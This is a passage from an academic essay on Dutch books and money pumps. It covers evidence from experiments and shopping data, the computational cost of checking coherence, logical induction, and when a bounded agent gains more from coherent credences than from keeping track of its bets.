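If nobody trades against them, people may lose very little by reversing. Glenn Harrison argued in 1994 that participants in the standard experiments had almost no reason to be careful. The experimenters usually asked participants to state a selling price for a bet, then drew a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as the stated price, the participant sold the bet for the amount of the offer; otherwise, they played it. A participant who overstated their price therefore lost out only if the offer fell between the bet's true value to them and their stated price.

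Harrison estimated the average cost at about 0.6 cents per decision. Each decision had a 1 in 18 chance of counting, so this amounts to about 12 cents per decision that counted, on bets worth between $1.67 and $3.85.

Braga replies that Harrison could count only the visible part of the cost. Someone might prefer the safe bet but price it at $3 and the long shot at $5. If their price for the safe bet is right, the long shot is worth at most $3 to them, so they have overpriced it by at least $2. But if it is worth only $1 to them, they have overpriced it by $4. Doubling the error makes a loss twice as likely and, on average, twice as large, so the expected loss rises from 20 cents to 80 cents if offers range evenly from nothing to $10. Harrison also counted no cost when someone's answers were consistent but their prices were wrong.

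Braga's objection shows that the losses could be several times larger than Harrison thought. They would still be much smaller than the $2 price gap, which a bookie could take from the same person with certainty, as often as that person let him.

Ordinary market experience might remove reversals even if no bookie exploits them. James Cox and David Grether tested this in 1996 by having people sell the same bet in five auctions in a row. In one version, the person who asked the lowest price sold the bet at the second-lowest price. Among people who chose the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% in the first auction to 28% in the fifth. Among those who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safe bet higher rose from 8% to 33%. The two rates ended up close together, so the remaining reversals looked more like random error.

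Loomes and colleagues suggest that people's prices in this kind of auction may become more consistent with their choices by accident. The market price is usually below the typical asking price, and people who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their price towards the last one they saw. Prices for long shots have the most room to move. Loomes and colleagues ran auctions designed to control for this effect, and examined market prices as well as individual answers. The gap between buying and selling prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversal did not decrease.

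A market can fail to correct a mistake because the mistake doesn't always lose money. Suppose someone bids $5 for an item worth $3 to them, and the other bids determine the price. If the price is $2, they buy the item and gain $1. If it is $6, they buy nothing. They lose money only if the price falls between $3 and $5, and otherwise get no sign that they bid too much.

Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, interpret the existing experiments more favourably. They find that stable preferences with random errors explain the data well when payments reward truthful answers. Someone who fits this description is harder to exploit but not immune. A bookie can trade on a random inconsistency once he has seen it, but can't plan the trade in advance because he doesn't know which bet the person will overprice.

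### What a bookie could take from shoppers

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used supermarket records to look for inconsistent preferences outside the laboratory. They inferred these preferences from what households bought as prices changed.

Suppose coffee costs $6 and cereal costs $4 one month, and the prices swap the next. A household buys three packs of coffee and one of cereal the first month, then one of coffee and three of cereal the second. It spends $22 each month, but in either month it could have bought the other month's basket for $18, so it seems to prefer each basket to the other.

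A bookie could profit by doing the opposite. He would buy the coffee-heavy basket when coffee is cheap and sell it to the household at the prices of the month when coffee is expensive, and do the same with the cereal-heavy basket. He would make $4 on each. In general, if a household buys basket x at prices p and basket x′ at prices p′, his profit is

p·(x − x′) + p′·(x′ − x),

where p·x is the cost of basket x at prices p. The money pump index divides this profit by the household's spending. Here it is $8/$44, or 18%.

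Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four stores in a Midwestern American city from 1991 to 1993. They grouped the purchases into 26 periods of four weeks. Of the households, 396 made inconsistent purchases at some point. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 at the average monthly spending of $213, and few households had a typical index above 10%. Older, poorer, less educated and smaller households had higher values.

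No one took this money. Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrager "a fictional character" and take no side on whether real arbitragers drive inconsistent consumers out of the market. A real arbitrager would also have to wait for the same prices and habits to return, because in each pair of trades he buys one of the baskets at the later month's prices and then sells it at the earlier month's. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, defend the amount as a useful measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising a stable utility function. A household with a high index need not be any poorer for its inconsistency.

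Even the 6% may overstate the inconsistency. The records list shelf prices, but households often paid less by using coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as large as the usual coupon discounts could explain the violations, and could not rule this out for any of them. Their test is lenient by design, but they had to cut the assumed errors to a fifth of that size before even 5% of the violations looked too large to be accidental. Changing tastes could also produce violations. They checked ice cream, which people buy more of in summer, and found no sign that comparisons between seasons produced larger violations.

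A bookie would have had little trouble finding these violations. The 26 periods allow more than 10²⁵ cycles of trades, and in a comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the average index over all of them is computationally hard. But comparing the periods two at a time, which takes 325 comparisons per household, exposes 395 of the 396 inconsistent households, so an agent shouldn't count on its inconsistencies being hard to find.

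### Why competition may protect inconsistent people

Several bookies may compete for the same inconsistent customer, and Laibson and Yariv (2007) argue in *Safety in Markets* that competition protects such customers. They model an economy with competitive markets, in which consumers may have inconsistent preferences over time and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. They prove that no consumer in this economy makes a series of trades that simply leaves them with less than they started with. A monopolist could exploit the same consumers.

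The candidate with circular preferences over three academic jobs would pay a single dean $20 for each exchange. If several deans could offer the same exchanges, they would undercut one another until the fee only covered the cost of the paperwork. The candidate might still cycle through the jobs, but would pay almost nothing.

The same pressure could protect an agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p. A bookie who sells it both $10 tickets at $5.50 each makes a sure dollar, so a rival could sell the pair for $10.50 and still make a sure profit. Competition would push the price of the pair down towards $10, where the agent would lose nothing by buying it. The agent has to find the cheaper bookie, but it doesn't need coherent credences or a record of its bets.

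This protection covers only sure losses. Laibson and Yariv show that inconsistent preferences still change outcomes in a competitive market. And if the tickets cost $10 together, the incoherent agent can still buy just one, which may be the wrong one.

Transaction costs weaken the result. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that costly trading makes Dutch books plausible, but only if people misjudge their own future behaviour. This would be a reason to worry more about unforeseen changes of mind than about foreseen ones. The finding is consistent with the earlier example of an agent that foresees its loss to a persistent bookie, because that agent had only one bookie to deal with.

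Loomes and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why most people aren't exploited. They think open money pumps are rare in ordinary life except as confidence tricks, which people probably avoid by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. Someone who follows such a rule needs neither consistent preferences nor a good memory. But they will also turn down some good offers, and the rule doesn't help an agent whose job is to consider offers from strangers.

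### Probabilities stated by language models

Language models provide evidence about incoherence if we treat the probabilities they state as credences. In October 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors* reported a search for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers ran three kinds of test, with ten scenarios for each. In the first, they asked for the probability of an event and of its negation. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not, so at those prices it would pay $12.30 for two $10 tickets that together return $10. In the second, they asked about increasingly demanding thresholds. Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. In the third, they asked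 about the same event in different words. Gemini gave 3% to "at least 1,000 deaths" in a conflict and 10% to a death toll that reached "four figures".

When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and scenario type. When they asked related questions in a single chat, where the models could check new answers against earlier ones, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The researchers counted even tiny discrepancies and used a setting that lets answers vary at random, so some of the violations between chats may be noise. Some of the paired wordings also differ in meaning, since a court can block a rule without striking it down. Nobody placed any bets in the study. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) had earlier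 predicted that language models will bet badly, because the probabilities they assign to a sentence and its negation add up to less than 1. But those are probabilities of producing certain words, which can differ from the probabilities a model states when asked.

### The missing test of attention

None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for choosing between coherence and vigilance, in which someone with incoherent credences buys one ticket on Monday and is offered another on Friday. The laboratory traders exploited preferences rather than credences, and did so over minutes rather than days. The experiments also changed several things at once. Chu and Chu's participants lost money, saw exactly how they had lost it, and then answered the same question again. Any of these, or simply paying closer attention, could have made them more consistent.

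A few results hint that attention matters by itself. In 1994, Peter Bohm asked 26 Swedish students to choose between two used cars and to bid for both, and gave them five days to think. None of them bid more for the car they liked less. Braga suggests that with so much time and only one pair to consider, they may have noticed that their choice and their bids ought to agree. But he also doubts that used cars are enough like bets for people to reverse their preferences between them.

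*The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* separates attention from money more clearly. In its experiments, playing out the gambles changed people's answers even when their pay did not depend on the results. Stable preferences with random errors could then explain the answers, but could not when the gambles were purely hypothetical. The researchers think this is because participants could "keep score". But keeping score of results differs from keeping track of one's bets, and it may also have taught people what the gambles were like.

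The evidence from language models comes closest to a test of memory, because the same models answered the same questions with and without their earlier answers in view. A similar experiment with people could measure how much vigilance depends on a record. Participants would all get the same series of bets, some days apart, at prices based on their own credences, but only half would see a list of the bets they already held. If both groups had equally incoherent credences, the difference in how often they completed a Dutch book would show how much the list protected them. The rate in the group without the list would also give a realistic value for f, the chance of overlooking earlier bets, for which the calculation of expected losses used an assumed value.

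## What each policy demands, and which to adopt

To choose between coherence and vigilance, an agent has to compare the losses each policy prevents with the work each requires. Both can be very hard to carry out in full, but for different reasons, and each has its own shortcuts.

### Checking credences

To check whether its credences are coherent, an agent must find weights for the possible cases that would produce all of those credences at once, or show that no such weights exist. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, explains that it is equivalent to asking whether a Dutch book exists.

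A doctor thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but finds each gene in only 60% of patients. Suppose an agent accepts both claims about the next patient. It is certain that the patient has at least one gene from each pair, and it has credence 0.6 that the patient has any given gene. These credences conflict because three genes at 60% each average 1.8 genes per patient, which is less than two. A bookie can sell the agent a $10 ticket on each pair for $10 and buy a $10 ticket on each gene from it for $6.

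| Genes the patient has | Three tickets on pairs, bought for $30 | Three tickets on genes, sold for $18 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$30 | +$18 | −$12 |
| One | −$10 | +$8 | −$2 |
| Two | $0 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Three | $0 | −$12 | −$12 |

The conflict is hard to spot because it involves all six credences. If we remove any one of them, the other five are coherent.

Probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if we can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if we can also quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore let us solve every problem in NP quickly, but nobody knows of such a method.

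Finger gives a short proof that deciding whether a set of credences is coherent is NP-complete. If a set of k credences is coherent, some solution gives weight to at most k + 1 cases, so we can check that solution quickly. And if every credence is 1, the set is coherent exactly when all the propositions can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem of ordinary logic, which is NP-complete. Finger also describes a method that avoids listing every case, but the number of steps could still double with each additional credence.

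These results concern the hardest cases, and an agent can sometimes avoid them by building coherence in from the start. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* describes a robot with credences in 50 logically unrelated propositions. It would need 2⁵⁰ records, more than a quadrillion, to store a credence for every possible combination of true and false. If the propositions are also independent, so that learning one doesn't affect the probability of another, 50 numbers are enough, and any numbers from 0 to 1 will be coherent. Partial independence saves some space too. If warm weather explains both open windows and people on the street, for example, the robot needs five numbers for those three propositions instead of seven. These savings depend on assumptions that may be false. Even with them, revising the credences can take too long, so engineers usually add further approximations.

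An agent could also settle for less than full coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a paper on language models, proposes a scale on which an agent reaches level k if no bookie can make more than a small sure profit from bets on k or fewer logically related propositions. For any fixed k, the work of checking grows only as a power of the number of propositions, provided the agent can work out how the propositions in each small set are related. A hundred propositions make 4,950 pairs, but about 1.2 billion sets of six. An agent that checked every set of up to five credences would still miss the conflict about the genes. Dragonevskiy concludes that a bounded agent can be coherent only to some degree, which makes Staffel's case for partial coherence more pressing.

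### Checking a bet

A vigilant agent using the sure-loss veto only has to check whether accepting a new bet would make its portfolio lose in every case. It doesn't need to find weights for the cases, but this check can be just as hard. Suppose the agent holds no bets, and the bookie offers it a $10 ticket on a complicated logical formula for $1. If the formula is true in some case, the agent gains $9 in that case. If the formula cannot be true, the agent is certain to lose its dollar. To apply the veto to this one ticket, the agent therefore has to determine whether the formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem. The same holds at any price above zero and below the $10 stake.

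The veto usually takes less work because it covers only the bets the agent holds. An agent with opinions about 50 unrelated propositions may hold bets on only five of them. It then has 32 cases to consider instead of a quadrillion, and it can forget each bet once that bet is settled. A full coherence check has to cover every proposition on which someone might offer a bet.

A vigilant agent can also reuse its work. It can safely accept a bet if it knows of just one case in which its portfolio, including that bet, would not lose money. If it writes that case down, it can test the next offer by working out what the enlarged portfolio would pay in the same case, and it needs to look for another case only if the result is a loss. The lottery agent, for example, could use the case in which number 1 wins. This case is enough to approve the first 50 tickets. The 51st would bring the total to a loss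 of 2 cents in that case, so the agent checks the other 99 cases and finds that none is better.

If the search takes too long, the agent can refuse the bet. It will turn down some bets it could have safely accepted, but it will never hold a portfolio that is certain to lose. By contrast, an agent that runs out of time while checking its credences still doesn't know which ones it can trust.

These shortcuts don't work for the stricter veto or for Pruss's level-set method, which requires monotone credences. Checking monotonicity is hard too, because the agent has to know which propositions entail which others. One proposition entails another exactly when the first cannot be true while the second is false, so testing for entailment is another satisfiability problem.

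### The bookie has to search too

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) describes how a bookie can calculate the most profitable Dutch book. With the total size of the stakes fixed at $1, he looks for the combination of bets that maximizes his worst-case profit. This is easy when the only propositions are p and not-p, but each further proposition can double the number of cases, so in general the bookie's search is as hard as the agent's coherence check.

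To be certain of his profit, the bookie has to establish that the agent's bets would lose in every case. A vigilant agent has to check for the same thing when it applies the veto, so if it has as much time and skill as the bookie, it can recognise any sure loss that he can.

In practice, the bookie can spend a month preparing an offer that the agent has to answer in a minute. He can also start with the answer and construct the question from it. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of being offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Few people could do it, but someone who has just multiplied 181 by 457 already knows the answer. If a Dutch book requires that the bookie know no more logic than the agent, a profit made this way doesn't count as one, but the agent still loses the money.

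Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, makes this restriction more precise, using an idea from Ian Hacking. A case is personally possible for an agent if the agent hasn't ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A student who is halfway through checking a logical law has not ruled out the cases in which it fails. Pettigrew thinks the student isn't irrational to choose an option that is worse in every logically possible case, as long as it isn't worse in every personally possible one. A bounded agent could apply the veto to personally possible cases too. It would then need less logic, but would be protected only from bookies who had ruled out no more cases than it had.

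### Prices that no fast trader can exploit for ever

The bookie is limited too, so an agent might aim for prices that no bookie of limited speed could exploit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016) for agents uncertain about mathematics. Each day, the agent posts prices for tickets that pay $1 if a given mathematical sentence is true, and a slow process adds to the list of proved theorems. Traders look at the prices so far and decide how many tickets to buy or sell.

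The definition has three parts:

1. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to choose its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
2. On any day, the trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its tickets, calculated separately for each case that the theorems proved so far leave open. The trader exploits the agent if its net worth never falls below some fixed amount in any of these cases but can rise without limit.
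3. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the agent always charges 50 cents for a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2", and a trader buys one every day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. After that, the trader pays 50 cents each day for a ticket worth $1, so its gains grow without limit and the agent violates the criterion.

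A trader can profit even from bets that never pay out. Suppose someone proves "A or B", but neither A nor B can be proved. A trader that bought ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each has spent $5 on tickets worth at least $10 in every case the proof leaves open. If the agent kept selling at these prices, the trader would exploit it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. This is difficult because the traders respond to the prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should then buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is true, and sell it at any other price, because it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as the prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither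 at some price in between.

Prices that satisfy the criterion obey the laws of probability in the limit. If the price of a sentence kept rising and falling by a fixed amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. If sentences A and B were mutually exclusive, and the price of "A or B" settled at something other than the sum of their prices, a trader could repeat the usual three-ticket Dutch book every day.

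But the agent may have to wait a very long time. A trader whose gains stop at a billion dollars doesn't exploit the agent in this sense, so the agent could accept every Dutch book it was offered for a million days and still satisfy the criterion by pricing well afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently, and it has no procedure for choosing what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation an agent needs for a particular task.

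*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions. It describes an agent that estimates the reward of each choice it makes. The agent also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

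This is enough to rule out endless sure losses. Suppose the agent can always get a fixed reward by refusing to bet. A hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts exactly that reward is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the guaranteed reward. Since the agent doesn't overestimate on average, its long-run average reward is also at least that high. Oesterheld and colleagues show that agents with limited computing power can meet these requirements.

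*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) proves a similar result for prices on statements that no one can ever settle. The proof combines all the traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

All these methods protect an agent by changing its prices or choices with experience, so they are closer to coherence than to vigilance. They give a bounded agent a standard it can meet over an unlimited series of bets, but an agent that will face a bookie soon needs some other protection.

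### Coherence for agents that decide one matter at a time

Rabinowicz thinks that Dutch books support coherence only conditionally. An agent that understands logic and prefers more money to less can fall into a Dutch book only if it is disunified, meaning that it decides on each offer separately. If it chose among whole packages, it would see that refusing every bet is better than accepting them all. The argument therefore shows only that an agent that wants to decide matters one at a time had better be coherent, not that coherence is rational in itself. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) is an earlier statement of this view.

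A bounded agent has good reason to want this. Twenty offers that it can accept or refuse can be combined into more than a million packages. If the offers arrive over several months, it may also be unable to commit itself in advance. Rabinowicz gives more weight to Dutch books spread over time than to the classic ones, because everyone makes separate decisions at different times, while someone who receives several offers at once has to put on "artificial blinkers" to consider each without the others.

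Vigilance is a partial form of unification. A vigilant agent considers each offer together with its past decisions, but not its future ones. It doesn't have to compare a million packages, but it needs a record of its bets. It also remains exposed to persistent bookies if it expects its judgement to slip.

Levi replies that disunified decisions are irrational in themselves, even when they cost the agent nothing. An agent that could choose among packages but considers only single offers is ignoring options it knows it has. The fault then lies in how the agent makes decisions, so a Dutch book gives it no reason to change its credences.

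Rabinowicz answers that Levi demands too much, because people almost always ignore more detailed versions of the options they consider. He suggests two weaker requirements. First, the options the agent considers must cover every possibility, so that it is certain to take one of them. Second, if some available option is better in every case than one the agent considers, the agent must also consider at least one such better option.

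The disunified agent meets both requirements. For each ticket, it considers buying and not buying, which covers every possibility. Refusing both tickets is better in every case than buying both, but the agent never considers buying both as a single option. Refusing both is not better in every case than buying only one, because that ticket might win. Rabinowicz adds that Levi's standard would also condemn a unified agent, because such an agent considers only packages of bets and ignores the simpler options of accepting or refusing a single bet.

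The second requirement seems too easy to satisfy, because an agent can meet it by considering fewer options. Levi's complaint is fair when two tickets lie side by side on a table and the agent refuses to look at both. But no bounded agent could consider every package it might choose over a lifetime of offers, so Rabinowicz's conditional advice is more useful to it. He doesn't recommend always avoiding exploitation, though. An agent has little reason to satisfy some requirements, such as Reflection, except to prevent losses, and it may reasonably prefer to risk the losses.

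### When coherence pays for itself

If coherence lets an agent decide on bets separately, we can estimate how many bets it must expect before the effort is worthwhile. Let K be the one-off cost of making its credences coherent, and n the number of bets it will consider. Under vigilance, each bet costs c in record-keeping and checking. A share s of the bets would complete a Dutch book, and f and L are again the lapse rate and the loss from a completed book. Coherence is cheaper if

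K < n(c + sfL).

The numbers below are invented for illustration, with K set at $50.

| Situation | c | s | f | L | Cost of vigilance per bet | Bets needed to justify coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2¢ | 10% | 5% | $1 | 2.5¢ | More than 2,000 |
| Higher stakes | 2¢ | 10% | 5% | $100 | 52¢ | 97 |
| Worse memory | 2¢ | 10% | 50% | $1 | 7¢ | 715 |
| Cheaper records | 0.1¢ | 10% | 5% | $1 | 0.6¢ | 8,334 |
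| Fewer bookies | 2¢ | 0.1% | 5% | $1 | 2.005¢ | 2,494 |

In the first row, record-keeping makes up four-fifths of the cost, so the main benefit of coherence would be avoiding that expense. Losses matter more when the stakes are high. An agent can also reduce its lapses by spending more on its records. If spending an extra cent per bet halved the lapse rate in the first row, it would save only a quarter of a cent in losses. The extra spending would be worthwhile only if a completed book cost more than $4.

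The formula leaves out upkeep. A coherent agent has to revise its credences when new evidence arrives, and fit in a credence for each new proposition it considers. If this costs u per bet, coherence is cheaper only if

K < n(c + sfL − u).

In the first row, an agent whose upkeep costs 2.5 cents or more per bet should never pay for coherence, however many bets it expects.

The formula also leaves out the bad bets that vigilance allows. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p refuses the second ticket, but still loses 50 cents on average if a coin toss decides which ticket comes first. Counting these losses raises the cost of vigilance in the first row to 7.25 cents per bet, so coherence pays for itself after about 690 bets. This assumes that the agent settles on credences of 0.5 and 0.5, which lead it to refuse both tickets. With badly chosen credences, it could lose more than before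 despite being coherent.

Two of the quantities are especially hard to estimate. The share s may be tiny for most people, since there is little evidence that anyone exploits them in this way, but it could rise sharply if a bookie noticed that an agent kept poor records. The agent also can't be sure of K in advance, because it doesn't know how long finding and removing the conflicts will take. It could waste more time estimating these numbers than it would save by choosing the better policy. *Bounded Rationality* describes a sensible compromise from artificial intelligence: calculate more carefully when more is at stake. Pettigrew similarly proposes using the value of information to judge when someone ought to have reasoned further.

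Still, as a rough guide, an insurer that prices thousands of similar policies should make its prices coherent, because it reuses the same few credences and couldn't check each sale against all the others. Someone who makes a dozen unrelated bets a year would do better to keep a list. The same agent can follow both policies, using coherent credences for subjects it often bets on and a list for everything else.

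### Using a Dutch book as a warning

An agent can also start with vigilance and become more coherent as problems appear. It keeps its credences until it notices that a new bet would complete a Dutch book, then refuses the bet and corrects the credences that made the bet look attractive. The agent with credence 0.6 in both p and not-p would refuse Friday's ticket, notice that the two credences add up to 1.2, and lower each to 0.5. From then on, it could judge new bets on p without comparing them with earlier bets, except for Monday's ticket, which it bought based on its old credences.

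The mixed policy suits an agent that doesn't know whether its credences are inconsistent. Pruss raised this case when a reader of his blog recommended reconciling inconsistent credences. Bounded agents will often be in this position, because checking for consistency is hard. They can use a protective rule such as the level-set method in the meantime, and reconcile their credences when a Dutch book reveals a conflict.

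Before correcting anything, the agent should check that the inconsistency is real. A coherent agent whose credence in p falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between Monday and Friday will also find each ticket attractive when the bookie offers it. But if the change came from strong evidence against p, nothing is wrong with its credences. A useful test is whether the agent would accept both bets today. The agent with credence 0.6 in both propositions would, so it has a conflict to resolve. The agent that changed its mind would buy only the ticket on not-p, and may even be right to, since by its present credences the purchase gains 50 cents on average.

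Correcting one conflict can improve the agent's accuracy even if others remain. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier theorem to cover such partial corrections. Suppose the agent makes the smallest change, in squared distance, that satisfies the law it was breaking. Its inaccuracy on the squared-distance rule then falls in every possible case, by at least the square of the distance it moved. For example, changing 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p to 0.5 in each lowers its inaccuracy from 0.52 to 0.50, whether or not p is true.

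A correction may create a new conflict. If the agent also had credence 0.6 in "p and r", it would now be more confident of "p and r" than of p. It would have to make another correction, which might disturb the first. But the agent can't keep making corrections of the same size indefinitely. An agent with 100 credences has a total inaccuracy of at most 100, so without new evidence it could make no more than 5,000 corrections that each lowered the total by 0.02.

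But the agent shouldn't aim only to avoid Dutch books, as Dragonevskiy's experiments with language models show. Training the models against a program that played the bookie reduced the sure profit from bets on statements and their negations about a hundredfold, but half the training runs ended with uninformative credences. Adding a term for calibration, which measures how well stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true, solved this problem without reducing the models' accuracy on their tasks. In a larger model, though, low incoherence went together with near-certainty about most questions, which shows that an agent can make its credences agree with each other by being far too confident.

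The warning may also come late. The lottery agent has bought 50 bad tickets before the veto applies, and a large portfolio of unrelated bets can hide a sure loss completely. An agent following the mixed policy should therefore check related bets as a group, and examine its credences whenever it bets repeatedly on the same question. By its second lottery ticket, the agent could have added up its credences in the 100 numbers and found a total of 2.
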